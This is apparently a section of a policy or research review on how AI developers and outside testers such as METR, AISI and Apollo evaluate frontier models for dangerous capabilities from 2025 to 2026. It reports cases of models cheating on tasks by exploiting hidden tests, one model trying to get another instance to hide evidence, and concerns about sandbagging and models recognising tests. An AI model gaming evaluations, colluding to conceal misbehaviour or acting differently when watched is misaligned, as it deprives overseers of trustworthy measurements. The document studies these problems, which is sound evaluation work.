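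## Stronger elicitation, precautionary ratings and untested Pro versions (May 2025 to summer 2026)

Eight weeks after OpenAI released o3, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) extended the complaints about single models to most of the conclusions leading developers had published that their models were below a threshold. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported test results, some of them strong, without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. He also accused them of underelicitation. Over the next year, OpenAI tested one model after deliberately training it for misuse, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped claiming that certain models were below a threshold, and METR got more information from OpenAI. OpenAI also kept selling "Pro" versions of its models, which spend more computation on each answer, mostly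 without separate risk tests.

### Scores without a stated meaning

Stein-Perlman's main biology example was o3, which OpenAI had placed just below the High threshold. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said that scores on one were nearing the maximum, and by Stein-Perlman's reading, its models matched or beat human experts on the other three. He argued that such scores look like evidence of dangerous ability, and that OpenAI never explained why they weren't or what score would have changed its conclusion, though he did not conclude that o3 had reached High.

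He overstated the scores a little, because no version of o3 reached the higher of OpenAI's two expert baselines on the test of faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI could have built an argument on this, since a novice who can't work out why an experiment failed may not get much further. Two months later, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, came close to making that argument when it identified protocol debugging as the ability furthest from expert level. But OpenAI had not said in the o3 card that this test was decisive.

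OpenAI said its models were not High in cybersecurity because they did not succeed sufficiently at professional hacking challenges and could not complete realistic network attacks without being given solution code. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Deep Research, an OpenAI agent for online research, had solved 70% of the professional challenges without internet access. A later paper by Wallace and colleagues gives two possible thresholds for a sufficient score. A chart caption puts the professional human level at 50%, while the main text uses 75% as the target when estimating how many attempts a model would need. Deep Research's 70% and o3's 59% both fall between these figures.

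His objection does not apply to OpenAI's evidence from the simulated network attacks, which o3 had failed to complete without help. The rating was therefore better supported than OpenAI's explanation of the hacking scores suggests.

Stein-Perlman's evidence of underelicitation included scores on part of RE-Bench. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, but METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but Anthropic did not give one.

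Scores also depended on how many attempts a model was allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Even that rule would miss a model with a 10% success rate about a third of the time. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and Anthropic were now allowing one attempt on AI research tasks.

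He called these examples cherry-picked and said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can change a score a great deal, but not that a typical score was far too low. The charge about missing explanations is stronger, because anyone can check it against the published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, also recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

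No developer replied in the comments on the post. One commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require the long memory and continual learning that real work does. That may justify discounting an expert-level score, but the developers would have to state this reason and show how large the discount should be. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results affected developers' decisions much.

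### What the companies promise about elicitation

Whether companies commit in advance to adequate elicitation is a separate question from what they report afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a SaferAI study, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it gives moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

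Stelling and colleagues asked whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. A good answer explains why testing would give an upper bound on what attackers could get out of the model with the resources and methods available to them. For example, the company might test a model fine-tuned for the task or one without refusals, and report how much computing power the fine-tuning used. Another criterion covers improvements that people invent after the tests. Companies get credit for stating a safety margin for these improvements and justifying its size. Most conclusions that a model is below a threshold include no such margin for elicitation.

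| Company | Justifies its elicitation | Accounts for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, xAI | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's score of 90% may seem odd after Adler's complaints about its fine-tuning tests. The researchers scored written commitments at face value, and they warn that a company may do more than it promises or fail to keep its word. They also acknowledge that they did not assess whether the promised processes were any good, and that their scores involve judgment. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.)

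A good description of elicitation is only part of a testing policy. Under the study's weights, OpenAI averages 36% on the five criteria for capability testing and Anthropic averages 64%. OpenAI got no credit for how often it promises to repeat its tests, while Anthropic got full marks. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it rewrote in 2026.

### Training a model to be dangerous

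OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so an attacker could train away the model's refusals and run it without OpenAI's monitoring. Safeguards therefore could not make up for a mistaken rating, and OpenAI needed a good estimate of what an attacker could do with the model.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They applied OpenAI's most effective internal techniques to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

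They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while reasoning and gave it specialised questions from public and internal datasets. The model was weakest at debugging protocols, so they also had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

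For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal, hacking tools and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions. They kept the professional challenges for the final test.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (faulty protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
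| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | Within noise of the other three |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | Worse | Significantly better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio's four outside biology tests gave similar results. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training.

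In the test of long answers on biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI needed the exercise to measure the model's knowledge, because the released model's score reflected only its refusals.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the tests. The fine-tuned agent did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. The researchers also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four points. The same model can therefore need a much larger elicitation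 allowance for one kind of test than for another.

These tests may not have shown the worst case, because many of the failures in cybersecurity had little to do with hacking. The agent mismanaged its time, had trouble parsing tool calls, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches. Better scaffolds can fix some of these failures, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were basic and that more elaborate ones had helped in other studies. They also had little training data for some skills, and note that adding back the biology documents filtered out before training might help an attacker. OpenAI's conclusion about cybersecurity still had a wide margin for error, because the model completed none of the simulated attacks without hints.

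More attempts would help an attacker in some settings. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on private machines might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would be easier to notice.

For biology, OpenAI relied on a comparison with o3, which it had judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. OpenAI elicited gpt-oss's capabilities well, but the conclusion depends on o3's rating, which Stein-Perlman had criticised OpenAI for not explaining. If o3's scores already met the High threshold, matching them would not show that gpt-oss was below it.

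Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to estimate how much its release would add to what attackers could already download. They did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which errs on the side of caution. They warn, however, that a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to High without any single release looking important.

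The study used a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI had done with o1, but the mismatch with the final model matters less here because the researchers then trained the checkpoint much harder for misuse. Any remaining differences were probably small compared with the effect of that training.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

A developer that keeps control of its model can also apply safeguards as a precaution when it can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because the model might have had dangerous abilities related to biological weapons. OpenAI treated two systems as High in biology and chemistry that summer: ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, in July, and the main reasoning model of GPT-5 in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company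 had no definitive evidence that this model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the precautionary approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this without proof. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *L* the harm to expect if it has and the developer releases it without safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, precaution is worthwhile whenever

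*p × L > C, or p > C/L.*

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, any probability of harm above 1% is enough to justify them. For a model close to the threshold, no amount of testing described so far could reliably bring that probability below 1%, so applying the safeguards as a precaution can cost less than another month of elicitation.

Precautionary ratings make disputes over underelicitation matter much less. Anthropic already has ASL-3 safeguards in place for Opus 4, so evidence that better prompts would raise the model's score gives the company no reason to add them. But the developer now has to show that those safeguards work, and Stelling and colleagues found little assurance of this in the frameworks. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own standards, and none set a measurable target such as a maximum rate of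 successful jailbreaks.

A developer that gives one model a higher risk rating as a precaution must still justify the lower ratings of its weaker models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, it said that Sonnet 4 remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern for biological weapons. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept stressing that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe. Anthropic had earlier said of Sonnet 3.7 that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous ability. It did not repeat this for the Claude 4 models or explain whether its view had changed.

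The approach gets more expensive at higher thresholds. A High rating in biology requires OpenAI to add safeguards to a product it can still sell. At Critical, the level above High, it has committed to halting further development until it has adequate safeguards, so *C* is much larger. The potential harm is also larger, which may justify the cost. But a developer has a stronger financial reason to conclude that a model is below Critical than to conclude that it is below High, so evidence about what the model can do becomes important again.

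### More information for METR

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 and more information from OpenAI than it had worked with before. METR's *Evaluation reports* page dates the evaluation to 7 August 2025 and lists it as a partnership with the developer. METR focused on catastrophic loss of control, particularly whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and survive without human control.

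METR had OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist and could also use another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which may reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that a model's outputs do not. Partly from this review, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. METR also found many cases of cheating through the review.

Some experimental evidence supports this method. METR gave models clues to tasks they could not otherwise solve, and studied whether an automated monitor could tell when the models used the clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information to reveal that it had done so. A model that can underperform without planning it in writing would be harder to catch, and so would one that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Still, reading a model's reasoning checks for a fault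 that better prompts and longer access would not necessarily remove.

METR judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was also unlikely to pose the risks it had assessed. This was more useful than a judgment about one checkpoint, because OpenAI would keep improving its models after METR's assessment.

In November 2025, METR checked its earlier forecast against OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model to be a low-risk incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access that would matter for these risks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the existing trend. The forecast had held for about three months, although METR had both made the forecast and assessed the result.

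A rough estimate of six months' progress can start from 350 minutes, the top of METR's range for Codex-Max, to allow for a measurement that was too low. If time horizons double every seven months, six months multiplies that figure by 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, giving about ten and a half hours. If they double every four months, the multiplier is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, giving about sixteen and a half hours. Both are far below the month or more that OpenAI associates with a real research project. The conclusion would hold at either growth rate, but not after a sudden change in how OpenAI trained its models, which is why METR's conditions matter.

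Outsiders can't check OpenAI's private answers. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on Codex-Max, though that doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. METR called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

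### The Pro versions

Since o1, OpenAI has sold some of its reasoning models in a more expensive Pro version. The company describes GPT-5 Pro as the GPT-5 reasoning model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation run simultaneously on the same question. Outsiders think Pro versions generate several lines of reasoning and select the best.

How much this helps depends on the selection. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, that the system makes *n* independent attempts, and that it picks a correct one with probability *q* whenever there is at least one to pick. Its success rate is

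*q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).*

With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *n* = 8 and *q* = 0.7, the rate more than doubles, from 30% to 66%. If the system picks at random, *q* falls to about 0.32 and the gain disappears. Both results fit the mixed record of such methods. Choosing among options helped o1 considerably in METR's tests, while taking the most common of several answers did not improve gpt-oss's performance in biology.

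| Pro version | What OpenAI published about its risks |
|---|---|
| o1 pro (December 2024) | The o1 system card did not cover it |
| o3-pro (2025) | A reference to the o3 system card, because both use the same underlying model |
| GPT-5 Pro (August 2025) | Separate biology results, with other safety results carried over from the standard model |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | No system card of its own |
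| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | No system card of its own |

Mowshowitz complained about o1 pro and again about o3-pro, and he wanted to see o3-pro's results on OpenAI's charts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had better uses for its time, it should have said so.

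OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-5 Pro. It did not repeat safety evaluations such as those for forbidden content, because it considered the standard model's results "strong proxies". It tested the Pro version separately on biology because parallel computation can raise scores on some evaluations and the standard model was already near the High threshold. This division is sensible because extra attempts are more likely to produce a correct answer to a difficult biology question than to change whether a model refuses a request, and a small gain matters most near a threshold.

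The dispute returned in March 2026, when Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) published *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* on LessWrong, objecting to the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had published a system card for the standard version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, on the day Pro was released, but the pair found no public safety tests of Pro and were prepared to bet that OpenAI had not run a comparable set internally. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards would limit misuse.

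They had noticed the gap by accident. While testing another company's model, they ran LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard GPT-5.2, at a cost of $6,000, and got surprisingly high scores. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They could not find official biology results for comparison. Their best guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest model for some sensitive biology tasks for at least the eight weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

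For GPT-5.4 Pro, they cited benchmark scores such as 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6. These figures help show that Pro was among the best systems available, but the comparison omits the standard GPT-5.4 model that OpenAI had tested, so it does not show how much Pro improved on that model.

After a reader pointed out the history, the authors added a prominent correction acknowledging that the gap dated back to at least o3-pro, that others had complained about it before, and that Pro was probably a scaffold around the standard model rather than a new model. Mowshowitz's complaint about o1 pro suggests the gap began even earlier. The authors still stood by their recommendations, because the whole system can be more capable than the model inside it. OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it separately for developers, so it presumably thinks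 the difference matters.

The reader who prompted the correction also suggested a defence of OpenAI: if testing shows that the underlying model is safe to release even when malicious users add their own scaffolds, it should be safe with OpenAI's scaffold too. This argument holds only if the tests used scaffolds as good as Pro's or made allowance for them. Testing a standard model with one attempt per question would not meet that condition.

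A precautionary High rating provides a better defence. If OpenAI already treats the standard model as High and applies the same safeguards to Pro, a higher Pro score cannot trigger further High safeguards. OpenAI had given that precautionary rating to GPT-5 in biology and to GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. The argument would cover GPT-5.4 Pro in any category where OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating. It would not cover a category where the standard model was just below High, nor would it show that Pro was below Critical.

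OpenAI did not rely on this argument for GPT-5. It treated the standard model as High in biology and still measured the Pro version, which could help show whether the precaution had become necessary. Repeating only the tests nearest to a threshold would cost much less than repeating them all. Mahajan and the co-author recommended that an outside team of one to three people prepare a standard set of existing tests and run it whenever a developer releases a major model without a substantive system card. They named cost as the main obstacle. A commenter suggested approximating the Pro version by querying the standard model several times and asking a model to choose the best answer.

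## When more testing no longer gives a firm answer (2026)

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. It could not produce a time horizon that it trusted, even though it had received much of what it lacked in earlier tests. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own Codex harness, whereas with o1 METR had to guess which tool formats the model knew. METR also received a "railfree" version, which it does not define but which presumably lacks the usual safeguards.

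### Three time horizons for one model

The problem was cheating, which METR had already found in about 1% of o3's attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

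METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | What the rule assumes | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | Sol would have failed honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | Sol would have done as well as in its other attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Sol would have succeeded honestly | Over 270 hours | – |

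The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four to seven months, the choice of scoring rule matters as much as 1.5 to more than 2.5 years of progress. Seven months earlier, METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spanned less than five hours.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take skilled humans eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The discarded attempts are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

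The curve behind the time horizon explains why the estimates lie so far apart. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *t*, solving METR's curve for the horizon gives

*h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).*

Suppose for simplicity that β = 1 and that a model makes 100 attempts at 12-hour tasks, with 48 honest successes, 12 honest failures and 40 cheating attempts. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 48% and a horizon of 11 hours. Discarding it gives 80% and 48 hours, and counting it as success gives 88% and 88 hours. This invented example simplifies METR's method, which fits a curve to tasks of many lengths, but it shows that when a model passes most of the longest tasks, the horizon depends on the small number of attempts it fails. Reclassifying a handful of runs can then move the estimate by days.

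More attempts under the same conditions would not have helped, because Sol would presumably have kept cheating. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks might have helped. METR notes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators can fix part of the problem by changing the tests.

### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The time horizon estimates could not support that conclusion, because the month of work that OpenAI treats as the minimum for a real research project, about 170 hours, lies between the second and third estimates.

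METR relied on results from other benchmarks, which OpenAI shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on this evidence, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This argument is reasonable for a threshold as high as Critical, because a model that could do all of an AI company's research without people would probably score far above its rivals on many tests, whatever happened on METR's. The argument would be weak for a threshold just above the current best models, because a trend cannot rule out the sudden jump that a test is meant to catch. METR's stated conclusion does not extend to High.

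The argument also depends on OpenAI for part of its evidence. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR drew some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems, the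 kind that embedded evaluators would later get.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new flagship reached a top score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores were published on the day the model launched in September 2026.

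ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model chooses what to write in its visible notes, and only those notes carry through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and using compaction for long conversations, as GPT-5.2-Codex had done.

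| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A plausible explanation is that in the Standard harness the model has to use much of its effort to repeat what it had already worked out, while the adapter lets it keep that work.

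OpenAI had made this complaint before Astra's launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it wrote that it had been puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low official scores, given what the model could do elsewhere. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels.

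OpenAI was in effect accusing an outside tester of underelicitation, which outsiders had been accusing OpenAI of since 2024. The complaint was justified. It shows how quickly a developer can find missing elicitation when a low score hurts its product, an incentive it doesn't have when the low score is on a test of dangerous abilities.

The use of two harnesses also led to a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

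ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. To find the limit of what a model can do, a tester should prefer the higher score, especially since any developer can use the features behind the adapter. If this had been a danger test with a threshold of 80%, the Standard result would have put Astra 17 points below it, and only an elicitation allowance of more than 17 points would have prevented the wrong conclusion. Covering the full gap between the two results would have taken an allowance of 37 points. Such gaps are not limited to OpenAI's models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

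### Academic papers lag further behind

Few academic papers describe their set-up in enough detail for a reader to make such an allowance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 results, 18,574 tested a model on a task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the models in 12,668 of these papers with the best publicly available model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

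The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one, a gap about 1.3 times as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median paper's gap was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts still stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

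The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The gap may be smaller in these papers because authors who report dates take more care to test recent models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the models in the other papers look older than they were when tested. In both groups, the typical model trailed the best one.

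Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they stress that a paper using an old model may still have reached the right conclusion. As an example of how small shortcomings could compound, they calculate that if nine features of a set-up each preserve 90% of a model's ability, only 39% (0.9⁹) remains, but they acknowledge that this treats the features as independent. Astra's results show how that assumption can fail. Cutting its reasoning effort from max to low removed 72% of its score in the Standard harness but less than 1% in the Provider Adapter, so no single figure describes what reasoning effort contributes.

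The audit means that a developer or regulator should not treat published findings that "AI" failed at a task as evidence of what the latest models can't do. It does not show that developers' own tests are equally out of date, because most of these papers were not assessments of a safety threshold.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The version of a model tested can also affect the results, though small samples make the effect hard to measure. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so capable at hacking that it limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one checkpoint around the time of the announcement and a newer one later.

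The Last Ones, one of AISI's tests, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times, so a larger budget does not explain the improvement.

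Chance might. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap this large would appear if both checkpoints were equally good. There were nine successes in 20 attempts. If those nine fell at random, the probability that exactly *k* of them belonged to the first checkpoint would be

*C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9),*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A split at least as uneven as three and six means that *k* is 3 or less, or 6 or more. Adding up those probabilities gives 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. Two identical models would therefore produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint, which could use up to 8 billion tokens in all.

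A second simulation, an attack on an industrial site called Cooling Tower, adds some evidence. The first checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one did in three of ten attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for this difference is 0.21. Combining the results from both simulations, while comparing the checkpoints only within each one, lowers the p-value to about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

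Other tests make it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the stronger version about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. The index includes AISI's simulations, so it is not a fully separate check, but large gains on several other benchmarks also contributed to the result.

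AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. This is probably right, though the results on The Last Ones would not establish it alone. Epoch AI also found that people had confused the two versions of Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version, while some early comparisons in which Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5 used the weaker one. As with o1, outsiders were judging a model by a checkpoint that its users did not have. The mistake mattered less here because Anthropic was already restricting access and was not claiming that the model's hacking skills were low.

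### Models that have outgrown the tests

AISI also had to weaken its own set-up to keep getting usable numbers. It calculates a time horizon for hacking from shorter tasks, with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

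The limit is defensible for tracking progress because every model is tested under the same conditions. But it makes the result unsuitable for concluding that a model is below a threshold, and AISI does not use it that way. Better elicitation would not solve this problem, because a test that a model always passes cannot show how much harder a task the model could complete.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it had not. The company had planned to rule out AI R&D-4 with benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cut-offs. On one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one.

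Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold could already bring it close. The respondents knew the work well and had used the model on it, so their judgment may be more informative than a benchmark of short tasks. But they were assessing their own employer's product, and outsiders cannot rerun the survey.

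In biology, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below its next threshold, CBRN-4, partly because experts working with the model still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. It admitted that this conclusion was less clear than it would have liked.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, argues that Anthropic's procedures were breaking down and that the company had decided to "basically proceed on the basis of vibes". He says that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that it has the ability or find better tests. That is a fair objection to setting a cut-off and then explaining it away when a model reaches it, but it gives too little weight to Anthropic's precaution. Because Anthropic was uncertain about the threshold, it prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required at AI R&D-4, and it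 already had the required level of security. The disputed rating therefore mattered less, as it had when OpenAI gave High ratings as a precaution.

Anthropic did handle the version problem well. It tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training, and based its capability assessment on the highest score any of them achieved. It therefore did not have to assume that the version without safety training was the strongest, an assumption that had been false for o1-preview.

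The company also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the testing software and analyse the results. It saw no significant risk in this because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that a misaligned model could tamper with the measurement of its own abilities, and that hurried staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

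### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research declined to provide a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness, its ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

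Apollo was testing how the model tends to behave, so its refusal does not undermine Anthropic's conclusions about capability thresholds. Refusing was the right decision given the evidence, and more useful to readers than reassuring results that Apollo did not believe. A longer testing window would have given Apollo time to develop the new experiments, though nobody can say whether they would have worked.

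AISI had three working days with an early snapshot and did report findings. It saw no attempts to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. In its tests, Opus 4.6 seldom mentioned that it was being evaluated, but was better than its predecessor at recognising a test when asked.

| AISI's measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.0% of interactions | 2.3% |
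| Identifies which of two conversations is the test | 72% | 80% |
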